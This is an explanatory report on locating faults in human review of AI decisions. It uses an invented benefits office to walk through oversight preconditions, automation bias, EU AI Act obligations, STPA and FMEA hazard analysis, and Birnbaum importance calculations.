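# Locating faults in the human review of AI decisions

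## What are the parts of a human review of AI decisions, and how does each fail?

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) to help make decisions about people often have a person check the software's output. For example, a hiring manager looks over a program's score for a recorded interview, or a case handler reads a recommendation before approving a benefit claim. Some checks happen before the decision takes effect and others afterwards, for instance when the affected person complains. The people, screens, rules and software involved in this checking make up an oversight process. A reviewer is a person in that process whose task is to approve, reject or change an AI recommendation.

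Oversight processes often fail, and quite different failures can look the same from outside. Methods for tracing a failure to the part that caused it come mainly from systems engineering and human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems. These methods all require a description of the parts.

### Human oversight and its layers

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law call for it. An employee who happens to notice an odd result does not count, because "deliberate" means that someone must have assigned the duty, trained the person and given them a place in the organisation. Oversight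 is effective if it makes harms less likely and less severe, so an office can employ reviewers and log every approval without having effective oversight.

The framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. The seminar's report, *Challenges of Human Oversight* by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, includes a legal overview by Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, in which "human oversight" can cover approval of every output, monitoring of selected samples, a stop button, or re-examination after a complaint. Reviewing individual recommendations falls under what Gaube and colleagues call error detection, in which a person finds inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. This is more demanding than a handover, where a person takes over once the AI has reached its limits, and less demanding than synergy, where person and AI together outperform either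 alone.

Gaube and colleagues separate a task layer from an oversight layer. The task layer contains the job itself, the AI system, its users and the organisation's arrangements for the work. In their medical example, an AI tool highlights suspected bleeding on a head scan and a radiologist or emergency clinician interprets the image. The oversight layer contains the duty to catch what goes wrong in the task layer, and the staff, technology and arrangements for doing so. In the example, these are a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses, a safety officer who watches for a decline in the model's accuracy, the audit software, and the hours the hospital allows for oversight. The layers consist of roles, and one person can hold several. A radiologist who uses the tool, overrides it and reports a pattern of errors is working in both layers.

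Oversight also varies in scope. Real-time oversight corrects individual outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight examines aggregate outputs over days or weeks and can lead to retraining or redesign. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. A reviewer who handles one claim at a time, however carefully, may have no way to see that the AI treats one group of claimants worse than another.

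Overseers follow the same loop at each of these distances. They monitor the task layer, assess the risk against the goals of oversight, decide whether to act, and intervene. They then monitor the results of the intervention as well. The radiologist, for example, notices a false alarm, judges that it endangers the patient, decides to override it, and changes the report.

Five preconditions have to hold for the loop to work, three for monitoring and two for intervention:

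- Information availability: the relevant cues reach the overseer in time. Monitoring suffers when cues are hidden, late or scattered across several systems.
- Information detection: the overseer notices those cues and picks them out from the rest. Poor interfaces, short viewing times, inattention and gaps in training all interfere.
- Information interpretation: the overseer weighs the cues correctly and judges how likely and how serious a problem is. Earlier beliefs and the perceived cost of intervening can distort the judgement.
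- Oversight capability: the overseer has the authority, skill and willingness to act, understands the situation, and coordinates with anyone who shares the duty.
- Intervention feasibility: a suitable intervention exists and is workable under the circumstances, given its effort, cost, urgency and risk.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises an older list by Sterz and colleagues, which sets out four things an effective overseer needs: the power to change outcomes, enough knowledge to recognise risks, control over their own conduct (they are not exhausted or drunk, for example) and the intention to do the job properly. Comparing this list with the five preconditions shows a limit of using the preconditions for diagnosis. An exhausted reviewer and a cluttered screen both impair detection but call for different fixes, so knowing which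 precondition failed narrows the search for the cause but does not identify it.

### Five stages in the life of a wrong recommendation

An invented benefits office illustrates these ideas. Its AI makes 1,000 recommendations a day on whether to grant claims, and 50 of them are wrong. Reviewers receive 800 of the recommendations over a 16-hour day, an average of 50 an hour, and the other 200 take effect without review. The reviewers approve nearly everything they see. The manager knows from claimants' complaints that some wrong decisions stand, but does not know why.

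Correcting a wrong recommendation in this office takes five stages. For each stage, the table lists the most directly relevant preconditions and an example of what might go wrong.

| Stage | What has to happen | Precondition | A possible fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | The case reaches a reviewer while a correction can still help | Information availability | A sorting rule treats small claims as safe and skips review |
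| Looking | The reviewer opens the evidence and attends to it | Information availability and detection | Payslips sit in a separate program that takes a minute to open |
| Recognising | The reviewer concludes that the recommendation is wrong | Information detection and interpretation | The reviewer has not learned of a change in the rules on part-time income |
| Rejecting | The reviewer acts on that conclusion | Oversight capability | Reviewers need a supervisor's consent to reject, and the supervisor is rarely there |
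| Taking effect | The rejection changes the outcome in time | Intervention feasibility | The payment program collects its instructions before the rejection arrives |

The stages match the preconditions only loosely in places. Gaube and colleagues define detection as both noticing a cue and discriminating it from others, so it covers both looking and recognising. They also count effort under feasibility, so if rejecting a decision means filling in a ten-minute form while approving it takes one click, they would call that a feasibility problem, even though it affects the rejecting stage. Unlike the preconditions, the stages come in a fixed order, which makes it practical to follow a case through them and count how many errors drop out at each one. An error that drops out at routing never reaches the reviewer, so the reviewer's knowledge makes no difference to it. If reviewers hardly ever reject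 anything, a broken link to the payment program can go unnoticed for months.

Stages describe what happens to a case. Roles, screens and organisational rules make it happen, and any of them can be at fault at any stage. Suppose that reviewers in the benefits office do not look at the evidence. The screen may show the AI's recommendation in large type and leave the documents two clicks away. A rule may require each reviewer to close a certain number of cases an hour. Or the role may be badly designed, so that the same people answer the telephone while they review. A full diagnosis therefore names both the stage that failed, in this case looking at the evidence, and the screen, rule or role that someone can change.

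### Symptoms and faults

A symptom is what an observer sees from outside the process. A perfunctory approval is one that a reviewer gives without the examination the review was meant to include. Excessive delay means that the review ends too late for a correction to help. A missed error is a wrong recommendation that nobody stopped. A fault is the condition in a stage, role, screen or rule that produces the symptom, and many different faults can produce the same symptom.

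Suppose a claimant at the benefits office loses support because the AI counted a one-off payment as a monthly wage. The case may have been among the 200 that no reviewer saw. A reviewer may have seen the case, but the payslip that would have settled the matter was in another program. The payslip may have been on the screen, but the reviewer was in the last hour of a long shift and read past it. Or a reviewer may have rejected the recommendation, but the payment program carried out the original decision anyway. The result for the claimant is the same, but the first failure calls for a new routing rule, the second for a better screen, the third for shorter shifts and the fourth for a software fix. None of these repairs would do much about the other three causes.

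Perfunctory approvals have just as many possible causes. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs, and long periods of passive monitoring, for which people are poorly suited. The cause can also lie at a later stage than the symptom. Reviewers who have found that their rejections change nothing may well stop examining cases, so a fault at the taking-effect stage shows up as carelessness at the looking stage.

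Delay can come from a queue, a missing document or a second signature, but also from reviewers' uncertainty about what their job is. Faas and colleagues ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. The participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or a little under 15 seconds each, and were told to think about how they would approach the task. Many tried to check every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. Afterwards they asked for, among other things, a clearer understanding of their role and responsibilities. The workshops suggest that a loosely defined role can lead to slow, exhaustive checking, and that under a firm deadline it might lead to hurried approvals instead. They were small and collected opinions and designs, so they cannot show how many grading errors a clearer role would have caught.

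### Automation bias

People so often attribute reviewers' missed errors to automation bias that the term can be mistaken for a diagnosis. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. It leads to omission errors, in which people overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, in which they follow a machine's wrong instruction despite contradictory information.

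In *Automation*, a report to the American space agency NASA, Skitka measured both kinds with 80 students on a simulated flying task. Some worked with an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that their other instruments were always right. The aid failed to announce six events, and the students who had it missed 2.44 of them on average, against 0.18 for those who worked without one. On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed 3.92 of the six on average; only one student resisted them all. Yet the students underestimated the aid, guessing that its instructions were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Excessive faith in the aid is therefore not a good explanation of their errors, unless they trusted it more than they admitted.

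Students at a simulator differ from professionals at a desk, but a review of the research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), concludes that automation bias occurs in experts too. It also concludes that the bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. On this evidence, a memo telling reviewers to be more careful is a weak fix.

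The label "automation bias" doesn't locate a fault either. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) lists the factors that psychologists suspect of causing the bias: tiredness, personality, training, workload, task complexity, accountability for the result, the information on the screen and how the interface presents it. Finding that the reviewers in the benefits office suffer from automation bias describes their behaviour more exactly, but the manager still has to find out which of these factors caused it.

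Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, classes an AI system as high-risk if it recommends to a case handler whether to grant unemployment benefit. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Article 14 will apply to such systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Systems for public authorities that are already in use by then will have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly.

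Laux and Ruschemeier object that the duty to make overseers aware of the bias falls on the provider, the company that supplies the system, although the bias appears in the organisation that uses the system. The provider can repair faults in the interface and the instructions, but the user organisation controls workload, staffing and the working environment, so it is the one able to repair faults there. Article 26 also requires the user organisation to assign oversight to competent people.

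### Why locate the fault before redesigning

If the manager of the benefits office responded to the complaints by replacing the whole process, with a new AI system, new screens and retrained staff, the work would be expensive and slow, and wrong decisions would keep reaching claimants in the meantime. It might also leave the cause unfixed. More reviewers don't help a claimant whose case never reaches one, and a better model still makes some errors, which would get through as before if the link to the payment program were broken. Changing a sorting rule or repairing that link might take only days.

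Changing the whole review process also puts the parts that work at risk. In Skitka's experiment, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, against 84 for those without it, so removing the aid to reduce automation bias would have made their overall performance worse. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment on software that warns doctors about prescriptions, found that correct advice cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect advice raised them by 86.6%. Laux and Ruschemeier add that measures against automation bias can go too far and lead people to discount sound recommendations. In the benefits office, 950 of the 1,000 daily recommendations are right, and reviewers who had merely become more suspicious would start to reject some of those.

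Failed oversight can also be unfair to the reviewer. Gaube and colleagues warn that when oversight fails, responsibility can shift from designers and organisations to the individual overseer, who becomes a scapegoat. The approval records the reviewer's name but not who wrote the sorting rule.

There is little direct evidence that locating faults first gives better results. Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template for documenting an oversight process and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down the roles and decision thresholds exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. The apparent remedy was to divide their duties more clearly, without changing the AI. But Gaube and colleagues filled in the template themselves, and they did not measure whether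 clearer roles led to fewer bad hiring decisions. Locating faults first also assumes that some part is faulty, but a process can fail even when every part works as intended.

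## How can the possible faults be listed before anything goes wrong?

The manager of the benefits office can list possible faults before collecting any data on them. Engineers routinely do this for aircraft and chemical plants, using methods known as hazard analysis, two of which suit an oversight process. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the manager starts from the harm and works back to the conditions that would allow it. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the manager starts from the steps of the work and considers how each could go wrong. Either method works for a process that is still being designed or one that already runs badly.

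### Losses, hazards and the control structure

STPA treats safety as a control problem. Someone or something has to keep a process within limits, using information about its current state, and harm follows when that control is inadequate. This lets an analyst describe people, software and management in the same terms, and it covers harm that arises even when no part has broken. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the work into four steps.

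The first step is to name the losses and hazards. A loss is the loss of anything that the people concerned value, such as life, money, privacy or reputation. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. The two are separate because designers control only part of what produces a loss. The engineers of a nuclear plant cannot control the wind, but they can control whether radioactive material escapes. Similarly, whether a claimant who is short of money loses their home depends partly on the landlord, while the decision on the claim is up to the benefits office. A short list for the office might read:

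- Loss 1: people who are entitled to support go without it.
- Loss 2: public money goes to people who are not entitled to it.
- Hazard 1: a wrong decision takes effect (leads to losses 1 and 2).
- Hazard 2: a decision comes after the payment was due (leads to loss 1).

Leveson and Thomas keep individual components and causes out of the list of hazards, because naming a cause this early makes it easy to overlook others. "Reviewers are careless" is a cause, so it does not belong on the list. Leaving it out helps a manager who already suspects the reviewers to consider other causes.

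In the second step the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who controls what. A controller sends control actions down to the process it controls, and feedback comes back up. Leveson and Thomas call the way a controller decides what to do its control algorithm. For a person, this consists of procedures, training and experience. Each controller also has a process model, its picture of the current state of things, usually called a mental model when the controller is a person. The table shows a simple control structure for the benefits office.

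| Controller | Control actions | What it controls | Feedback it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Sets the sorting rule, the hourly target and the shifts | Sorting software and reviewers | Number of cases closed, complaints from claimants |
| Sorting software | Sends a case to a reviewer or lets it through | Flow of recommendations | None |
| Reviewer | Approves, rejects or changes a recommendation | Payment program | None after the decision |
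| Payment program | Pays or withholds money | Claimant's payments | The bank's confirmation |

The reviewer also receives the AI's recommendation and the evidence on the claim. An entry in the table means only that a channel exists, not that anyone obeys the instruction or that the feedback is accurate.

Leveson and Thomas note that drawing the structure can alone make a flaw obvious, and the last column here shows three gaps. Reviewers never learn what the payment program did with their decisions. Complaints reach the manager but not the reviewers who approved the cases. No one learns whether the 200 recommendations a day that skip review were right.

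### Four ways a rejection can be unsafe

In the third step, the analyst looks for situations in which each control action would lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas call such a case an unsafe control action and distinguish four ways it can arise. The table shows these four ways for the action "the reviewer rejects the recommendation".

| Way of being unsafe | Example in the benefits office | Hazard |
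|---|---|---|
| Not given | The reviewer does not reject a recommendation to refuse a claim when the AI has counted a one-off payment as a monthly wage | 1 |
| Given wrongly | The reviewer rejects a recommendation to grant a claim when the claimant is entitled to support | 1 |
| Too early or too late | The reviewer rejects before the last payslip arrives, when that payslip would have confirmed the recommendation; or rejects after the payment program has collected its instructions | 1 |
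| Stopped too soon or kept up too long | If a rejection puts the case on hold, the hold lapses before a second officer has decided, or continues after the payment was due | 1 or 2 |

The fourth way applies only to actions that last over time. If rejecting is a single click, the analyst enters "not applicable", as Leveson and Thomas do for a flight crew that switches off a brake computer. They cover the danger of leaving the computer off for too long under a separate action, switching it back on. The office should therefore check what a rejection does in its software before marking this row "not applicable".

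A complete entry has five parts: the controller, the way of being unsafe, the action, the context and the hazard. The context matters most because failing to reject is usually correct, since most recommendations are right, and becomes unsafe only in a situation like the one in the first row. The context has to state the facts of the case, not what the reviewer believes about them. "When the reviewer trusts the AI too much" is a possible cause, so it belongs in the next step.

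Actions that involve an amount need further questions. A reviewer who changes a payment can change it by too little, by too much or in the wrong direction.

Leveson and Thomas say that the four ways are provably complete, but this applies only to the types of unsafe action. An analyst can still miss a context in which one of them occurs. An entry stays on the list even if a safeguard exists, because STPA is a worst-case analysis. For example, a claimant who is able to appeal may be too ill or too discouraged to do so. Reversing each entry then gives the office a requirement it can test, such as that every rejection must reach the payment program before the program collects its instructions.

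### From an unsafe action to its possible causes

The fourth step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could occur, or how a safe one could fail to take effect. In one of Leveson and Thomas's examples, an aircraft's automatic brakes do not come on after it lands. While the anti-skid function is working, the measured wheel speed can briefly drop to zero. If the software treats a reading of zero as proof that the aircraft has stopped, it will not brake. The fault is in the process model, since the reading is accurate and the brakes work.

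The first row of the table, in which the reviewer does not reject a wrong refusal, could have several such explanations. In one, feedback is missing. The payslip that shows the payment to be a one-off is in a separate program, and the review screen shows only the monthly income the AI calculated. The reviewer sees nothing that conflicts with the recommendation and approves it. Leveson and Thomas would also require the analyst to explain why the feedback is missing. Perhaps the office never asked the supplier to display the source documents.

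Alternatively, the payslip is on the screen, but the reviewer is wrong about what the AI does. An earlier version compared unusual payments with tax records, and the reviewer assumes the current one still does. An update removed the comparison, but nobody told the reviewers. A notice about the update might correct this belief, but showing more payslips would not.

The reviewer may also notice the error but follow a poor procedure. In Leveson and Thomas's example, a flight crew leaves a faulty brake computer on because the operating procedures do not tell them to switch it off when a fault warning appears. Similarly, the office's instructions might tell reviewers what to do about a missing document but not about a miscalculated wage.

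The last possibility is that the reviewer's decision doesn't take effect. The reviewer rejects the recommendation, but the payment program has already collected its instructions and ignores later changes. Leveson and Thomas put this in a separate class because the reviewer's action was safe but didn't affect the payment. It can still lead to the unsafe action in the first row if reviewers stop rejecting recommendations because their rejections change nothing.

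These scenarios place possible faults at the looking, recognising, rejecting and taking-effect stages. They leave out the routing stage because the analysis so far has covered only the reviewer. The 200 cases that skip review come up when the analyst asks the same questions about the sorting software's action of sending a case to a reviewer. The analyst therefore has to repeat the third and fourth steps for every controller.

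Leveson and Thomas also warn against shortening scenarios to single factors such as "payslip program is slow", because doing so hides how factors combine. A program that takes a minute to open may do little harm in an office without targets. At the benefits office's average of 50 cases an hour, a reviewer who worked alone would have 72 seconds for each case, and opening the program would take most of that time. A faster program or a lower target might solve the problem.

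The list of scenarios has no natural end, and beginners often find this step the hardest. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to build scenarios, partly to help new practitioners who get stuck and partly so that others can check the scenarios for gaps. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides prompts for AI-related causes in each part of a control loop.

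### STPA applied to AI systems

Most guidance on STPA concerns aircraft, power plants and similar machinery. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) tests whether it also works for AI by applying it to three cases. The first was a Dutch model that estimates premature babies' risk of late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection. The second was a Canadian project to set insulin doses by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions. The third was artists' use of text-to-image models to make video storyboards.

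The sepsis case is closest to a benefits office, because a physician decides what to do about the model's alarms. Rismani and colleagues found twelve unsafe control actions across three relationships in the model's use on the ward. The physician can order a blood test too late, too early, unnecessarily or not at all, and can make similar mistakes in diagnosis and treatment. The warning system can miss a case, or raise alarms that are false, late or too frequent. In one loss scenario, which involves several parts of the system, frequent false alarms lead clinicians to ignore or disable the alerts, and they then lack the feedback they need when a baby really is ill. An audit of the model alone could find acceptable accuracy and still miss the danger of a physician who misreads or overtrusts an alarm.

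In this case, the AI's place in the control structure also depends on whether physicians can disregard it. If they can, its alarm is feedback and they sit at the top of the diagram. If the hospital requires them to use the system, the alarm constrains what they do, and the system becomes a controller above them. The same could happen in the benefits office, where a reviewer who needs a supervisor's consent to depart from the AI, but not to agree with it, has less control than the job title implies.

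The other two cases produced different kinds of fault. No person approves the insulin doses, and the 17 unsafe control actions found in the working device were mostly technical, such as a dose that is too large or a pump that delivers at the wrong time. Their possible causes included a faulty glucose sensor and a badly designed reward for the learning program. In the storyboard case, many of the faults arose between teams. One team set the requirements for the training data and the content filters. If it was overloaded and delivered them late, the product team might go ahead with old filter settings. An office that changes its benefit rules faces the same risk if the new instructions reach reviewers after the new cases do.

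A smaller worked example concerns a judge who uses COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The judge might enter incorrect information because they misunderstand what the program needs, or because the program gives no feedback on the quality of what they entered. The judge might also leave out key information because the program has no field for it. All three would look like the judge's error, but the last two are faults in the program.

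Rismani and colleagues conclude that the four steps carry over to AI with some changes, set out in a guideline called PHASE. They widened the definition of losses to include harms such as loss of privacy or justice. They drew the boundaries of the analysis around activities such as collecting data or using the system, because developers control those better than they control what a model learns. They allowed a component to be a controller in one setting and a controlled process in another. They also added loss scenarios in which retraining, an update or wider use changes what the AI does faster than the safeguards can adapt. The third step needed little change.

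The study shows that STPA can generate plausible faults in AI systems, but not how many of them are real. The sepsis model was running in the background for research, without clinicians acting on it, and the insulin system was still at the research stage. There was no record of actual failures to compare the hazards with. The lead author, who carried out the analyses, instead checked them against published work and with experts. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that a diagram of control and feedback captures joint decisions and social influence poorly. In the benefits office, it might miss colleagues' habit of never overruling the AI on a Friday afternoon. The results also depend on the analyst, so Rismani and colleagues suggest having several people do the analysis separately and compare their lists.

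Language models can now do some of the listing. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used GPT-4o, by now an old model, to help analyse a simple app that recommends hiking trails. They identified 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, and merged the hazards into 50. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. When they examined their own plan for monitoring the app, they found that nothing ensured an operator would look at the dashboard regularly, or keep doing so after too many notifications. This fault applies to human oversight in general. People still have to judge which hazards matter, and Leveson and Thomas recommend keeping to about seven to ten.

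### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers have used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) since the 1940s, originally for military technology. The analyst breaks a process into steps and lists how each step could fail (the failure mode), what would follow (the effect) and why it might happen (the cause). The analyst then rates each failure mode from 1 to 10 on how severe its effect is, how often it occurs and how difficult it is to detect. Multiplying the three ratings gives the risk priority number, and the failures with the highest numbers get attention first.

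One row for the benefits office might look like this:

| Step | Failure mode | Effect | Cause | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer examines the evidence | Reviewer approves without opening the payslips | Entitled claimant loses support | Payslips are in a separate, slow program | 8 | 6 | 7 | 336 |

The priority number is 8 × 6 × 7 = 336. On the scales in *Online exams and the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study that used FMEA to look for unfairness in exams, a severity of 8 is "extreme", an occurrence of 6 is "medium", and a detection score of 7 means only a "slight" chance of detecting the failure. The detection score seems right here, because the office's records show the same approval whether or not the reviewer opened the payslips.

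*Assessment of the Exposure of Turkey Farmers to Antimicrobial Resistance* sets out a serious objection to multiplying the ratings. The ratings are ordinal, meaning that they put things in order without showing how far apart they are. The scale numbers "extreme" 8 and "minor" 4, but "extreme" is not necessarily twice as bad. Multiplying the ratings treats them as measured quantities. It also assumes that the same rating means the same degree of danger on all three scales.

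Suppose the table has a second row, for a scanner that often cuts off the last line of a payslip and so makes some payments slightly too low. The analyst rates this failure 5 for severity ("moderate"), 9 for occurrence and 7 for difficulty of detection. Its priority number is 315, so it ranks below the unopened payslips at 336. But the severity scale only has to keep its levels in order, so the office could equally have numbered "moderate" as 6 and the next level, "significant", as 6.5, leaving the others alone. The scanner failure's priority number would then be 6 × 9 × 7 = 378, and it would rank first, even though the analyst's judgement of both failures had not changed.

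The range from 1 to 1,000 also suggests more precision than the ratings contain. The thousand possible combinations of three ratings give only 120 different products, and a gap of 21 points between two failures may mean nothing.

The rest of the row is still useful. The office can keep the three ratings separate and look first at failures that are both severe and hard to detect. It can also count how often each failure occurs instead of guessing.

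### What each method finds and misses

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, often involving software or harm that occurred without any part breaking. They also claim that it took much less time and money. However, they developed STPA themselves, and their handbook refers readers to workshop presentations for the evidence.

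*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) reports a small comparison of both methods on text-to-image models at three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with others in a product, and using the product. The comparison drew on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight developers and evaluators. Both methods found technical failures and also social and ethical risks, which neither was designed to find. Each analysis of one stage took the lead author 10 to 12 hours, not counting the time needed to gather information, so the comparison did not show the large saving that Leveson and Thomas describe. Because the same person led all six analyses, ideas from one method could easily have influenced the other. Reflecting on the comparison in later work, Rismani and colleagues judged STPA to be the more structured way of finding sources of harm, and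 better at finding those that come from how a company organises its work.

An analyst of the benefits office could find different faults with FMEA than with STPA. Suppose that supervisors confirm rejections at the end of the afternoon, as their instructions require, and that the payment program collects its orders at noon, as its specification requires. An analyst using FMEA asks how each step could fail, and may find nothing wrong with either. An analyst using STPA asks whether a rejection can come too late, and so compares the two times. On the other hand, going through the work step by step, as in FMEA, is a good way to notice a scanner that cuts off the last line of a page. An analyst using STPA begins with managers, reviewers and their decisions, and could easily overlook the scanner, though STPA has a place for it as a source of bad feedback.

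FMEA is probably quicker for an orderly process in which each step can go wrong on its own. STPA works better when the trouble may lie between steps, or in what people know and are allowed to do, as in much of human review. An office with little time could ask STPA's four questions about only the few most important control actions, then ask FMEA's question about detection for each answer.

Either method produces a list of possible faults. The list can include plausible faults that never happen and omit common ones that nobody in the room thought of. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) shows how to test such a list. Two hospital teams had each used FMEA on the handling of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers compared the teams' maps of the process with observations of the work, showed the teams' findings to other health professionals,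 and compared those findings with the hospital trust's database of reported incidents.

The benefits office could do the same, but it should be cautious about its own incident reports. Claimants who are wrongly refused support may complain, but people who receive money by mistake have little reason to. Complaints would therefore confirm suspected faults that cause wrongful refusals far more readily than those that cause mistaken payments. For evidence that doesn't depend on complaints, the office can check the payslip program's log to see how often reviewers approve a claim without opening the document, and follow a few rejections through to the bank to see whether they changed the payment.

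## Which stage loses the most errors?

To find out which faults let the most errors through, the manager of the benefits office can estimate, for each of the five stages, what share of the wrong recommendations that reach it stay on course to be corrected. Multiplying the five shares gives the correction rate, which is the share of all wrong recommendations that the office corrects in time.

### The correction rate as a product

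A wrong recommendation has to pass all five stages, so:

Correction rate = P(routed) × P(examined, if routed) × P(recognised, if examined) × P(rejected, if recognised) × P(takes effect, if rejected)

The first term is the probability (P) that a wrong recommendation reaches a reviewer while a correction can still help. Each later term is a conditional probability that covers only the errors that passed the previous stage. For example, P(recognised, if examined) is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers conclude are wrong, among those whose evidence they examined, so cases that nobody opened do not lower it.

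Suppose the office arrives at the values below. The counts are daily averages, which is why they include fractions.

| Stage | Probability | Wrong recommendations still on course for correction (of 50) | Number that drop out here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 0.80 | 40 | 10 |
| Looking | 0.90 | 36 | 4 |
| Recognising | 0.50 | 18 | 18 |
| Rejecting | 0.90 | 16.2 | 1.8 |
| Taking effect | 0.95 | 15.4 | 0.8 |

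The office corrects about 15 of the 50 wrong recommendations, or 31%. Reviewers reject 16.2 of the 40 wrong recommendations they see, a catch rate of about 41%. Publishing only the catch rate would leave out the ten errors that no reviewer saw.

The sorting rule also does no better than random selection, since reviewers receive 80% of all recommendations and 80% of the wrong ones. Adding 20 percentage points to routing, so that every wrong recommendation went to a reviewer, would raise corrections by 3.8 a day, to about 19. Adding 20 points to recognition instead, from 0.5 to 0.7, would raise them by 6.2 a day, to about 22.

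### Birnbaum importance

Engineers measure this difference with Birnbaum importance, which is how much a whole system's reliability rises per unit of improvement in one part's reliability. *Component Importance*, Rausand's lecture slides on reliability theory, defines it as the partial derivative of the system's reliability with respect to the part's reliability. In a chain, where every part has to work, this is the product of all the other parts' probabilities of working. For recognition, it is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.62.

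The same number is also the probability that everything else works, so that the outcome depends on this one part. In about 62% of the office's errors, recognition alone would determine whether the claimant gets the right decision.

| Stage | Birnbaum importance | Extra corrections a day from 5 more percentage points | Extra corrections a day if the stage were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 0.38 | 1.0 | 3.8 |
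| Looking | 0.34 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Recognising | 0.62 | 1.5 | 15.4 |
| Rejecting | 0.34 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Taking effect | 0.32 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The weakest stage of a chain always has the highest importance. A stage's importance is the product of the other stages' probabilities, which equals the product of all the probabilities divided by the stage's own. Dividing by the smallest probability gives the largest result.

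A weak stage can lose fewer errors than a stronger one, because more errors reach the early stages. Suppose the link to the payment program deteriorates until only half of all rejections take effect. The link then loses 8.1 errors a day, fewer than the ten lost at routing. But repairing the link completely would save all 8.1, while perfect routing would save only two, since most of the newly routed errors would be lost at later stages. A manager who ranked the stages by errors lost would therefore put routing ahead of the link, even though repairing the link would save more errors.

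These calculations change one probability and hold the others fixed. The product is exact even if the stages affect one another, but a forecast based on it may not be. If the office sent all 1,000 recommendations to the same staff, a reviewer working alone would have about 58 seconds for each case instead of 72. If recognition then fell from 0.5 to 0.4, the whole gain from better routing would be lost. The newly routed errors may also be easier or harder to spot than the rest, for instance if they all concern small claims. Rausand restricts Birnbaum's measure to independent parts for this kind of reason. Miziuła and Navarro, in *Birnbaum importance measure for reliability systems with dependent components*, add that the measure's usual definitions agree when parts are independent but no longer agree when they are dependent.

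### Cost and room for improvement

The best repair also depends on how far a stage can improve. Rausand calls the gain from raising a part to a practically achievable level its credible improvement potential. Suppose ten of the office's 50 daily errors come from income that claimants never declared, and the files contain no sign of it. If those errors reach reviewers as often as the others do, no screen or training course can raise recognition above 0.8. The office can therefore gain at most about nine corrections a day at that stage, not 15. If the only affordable measure is a course that raises recognition to 0.55, the gain is 1.5 corrections a day, and better routing becomes the more effective repair.

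The order can change again when the work each fix requires is taken into account. Reviewing the 200 recommendations that now skip review would take four more hours a day at the present pace of 50 an hour. It would yield 3.8 extra corrections a day, or about one per hour of a reviewer's time. Displaying payslips on the review screen might take more work at first but very little each day after that.

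Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, did this kind of calculation for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps poor households in the United States buy food. Caseworkers make the decisions, and the simulated checks take place before payment. In one design, an AI system flags discrepancies in the case file for a reviewer. Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI flags 80% of the errors that leave a trace in the file and that reviewers correct 80% of the flagged ones, so this design corrects 64% of traceable errors. It corrects none of the others, such as those caused by wages from a job the applicant never mentioned.

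States with payment error rates of 6% or more will soon have to pay part of the cost of benefits. Of the 27 jurisdictions that start at or above this level, AI flags alone brought 19 below it. When Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions one at a time, the one about which kinds of error the AI can detect had the largest effect, with results ranging from 14 jurisdictions to all 27. In the terms used for the benefits office, the limit on what the AI can detect is at the routing stage, and better reviewers cannot remove it.

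Other designs sent reviewers to the cases that a statistical model rated as most likely to contain an error. Without a flag, reviewers needed ten minutes instead of five for each part of a case they checked, and had a 50% chance of correcting the errors in it. These checks alone brought 25 jurisdictions below 6%, and combining them with AI flags brought 26 below 6%. Where both designs succeeded, checks without flags typically took about seven times as much reviewer time. That ratio is only as reliable as the assumed success rates, and it excludes the cost of building the software.

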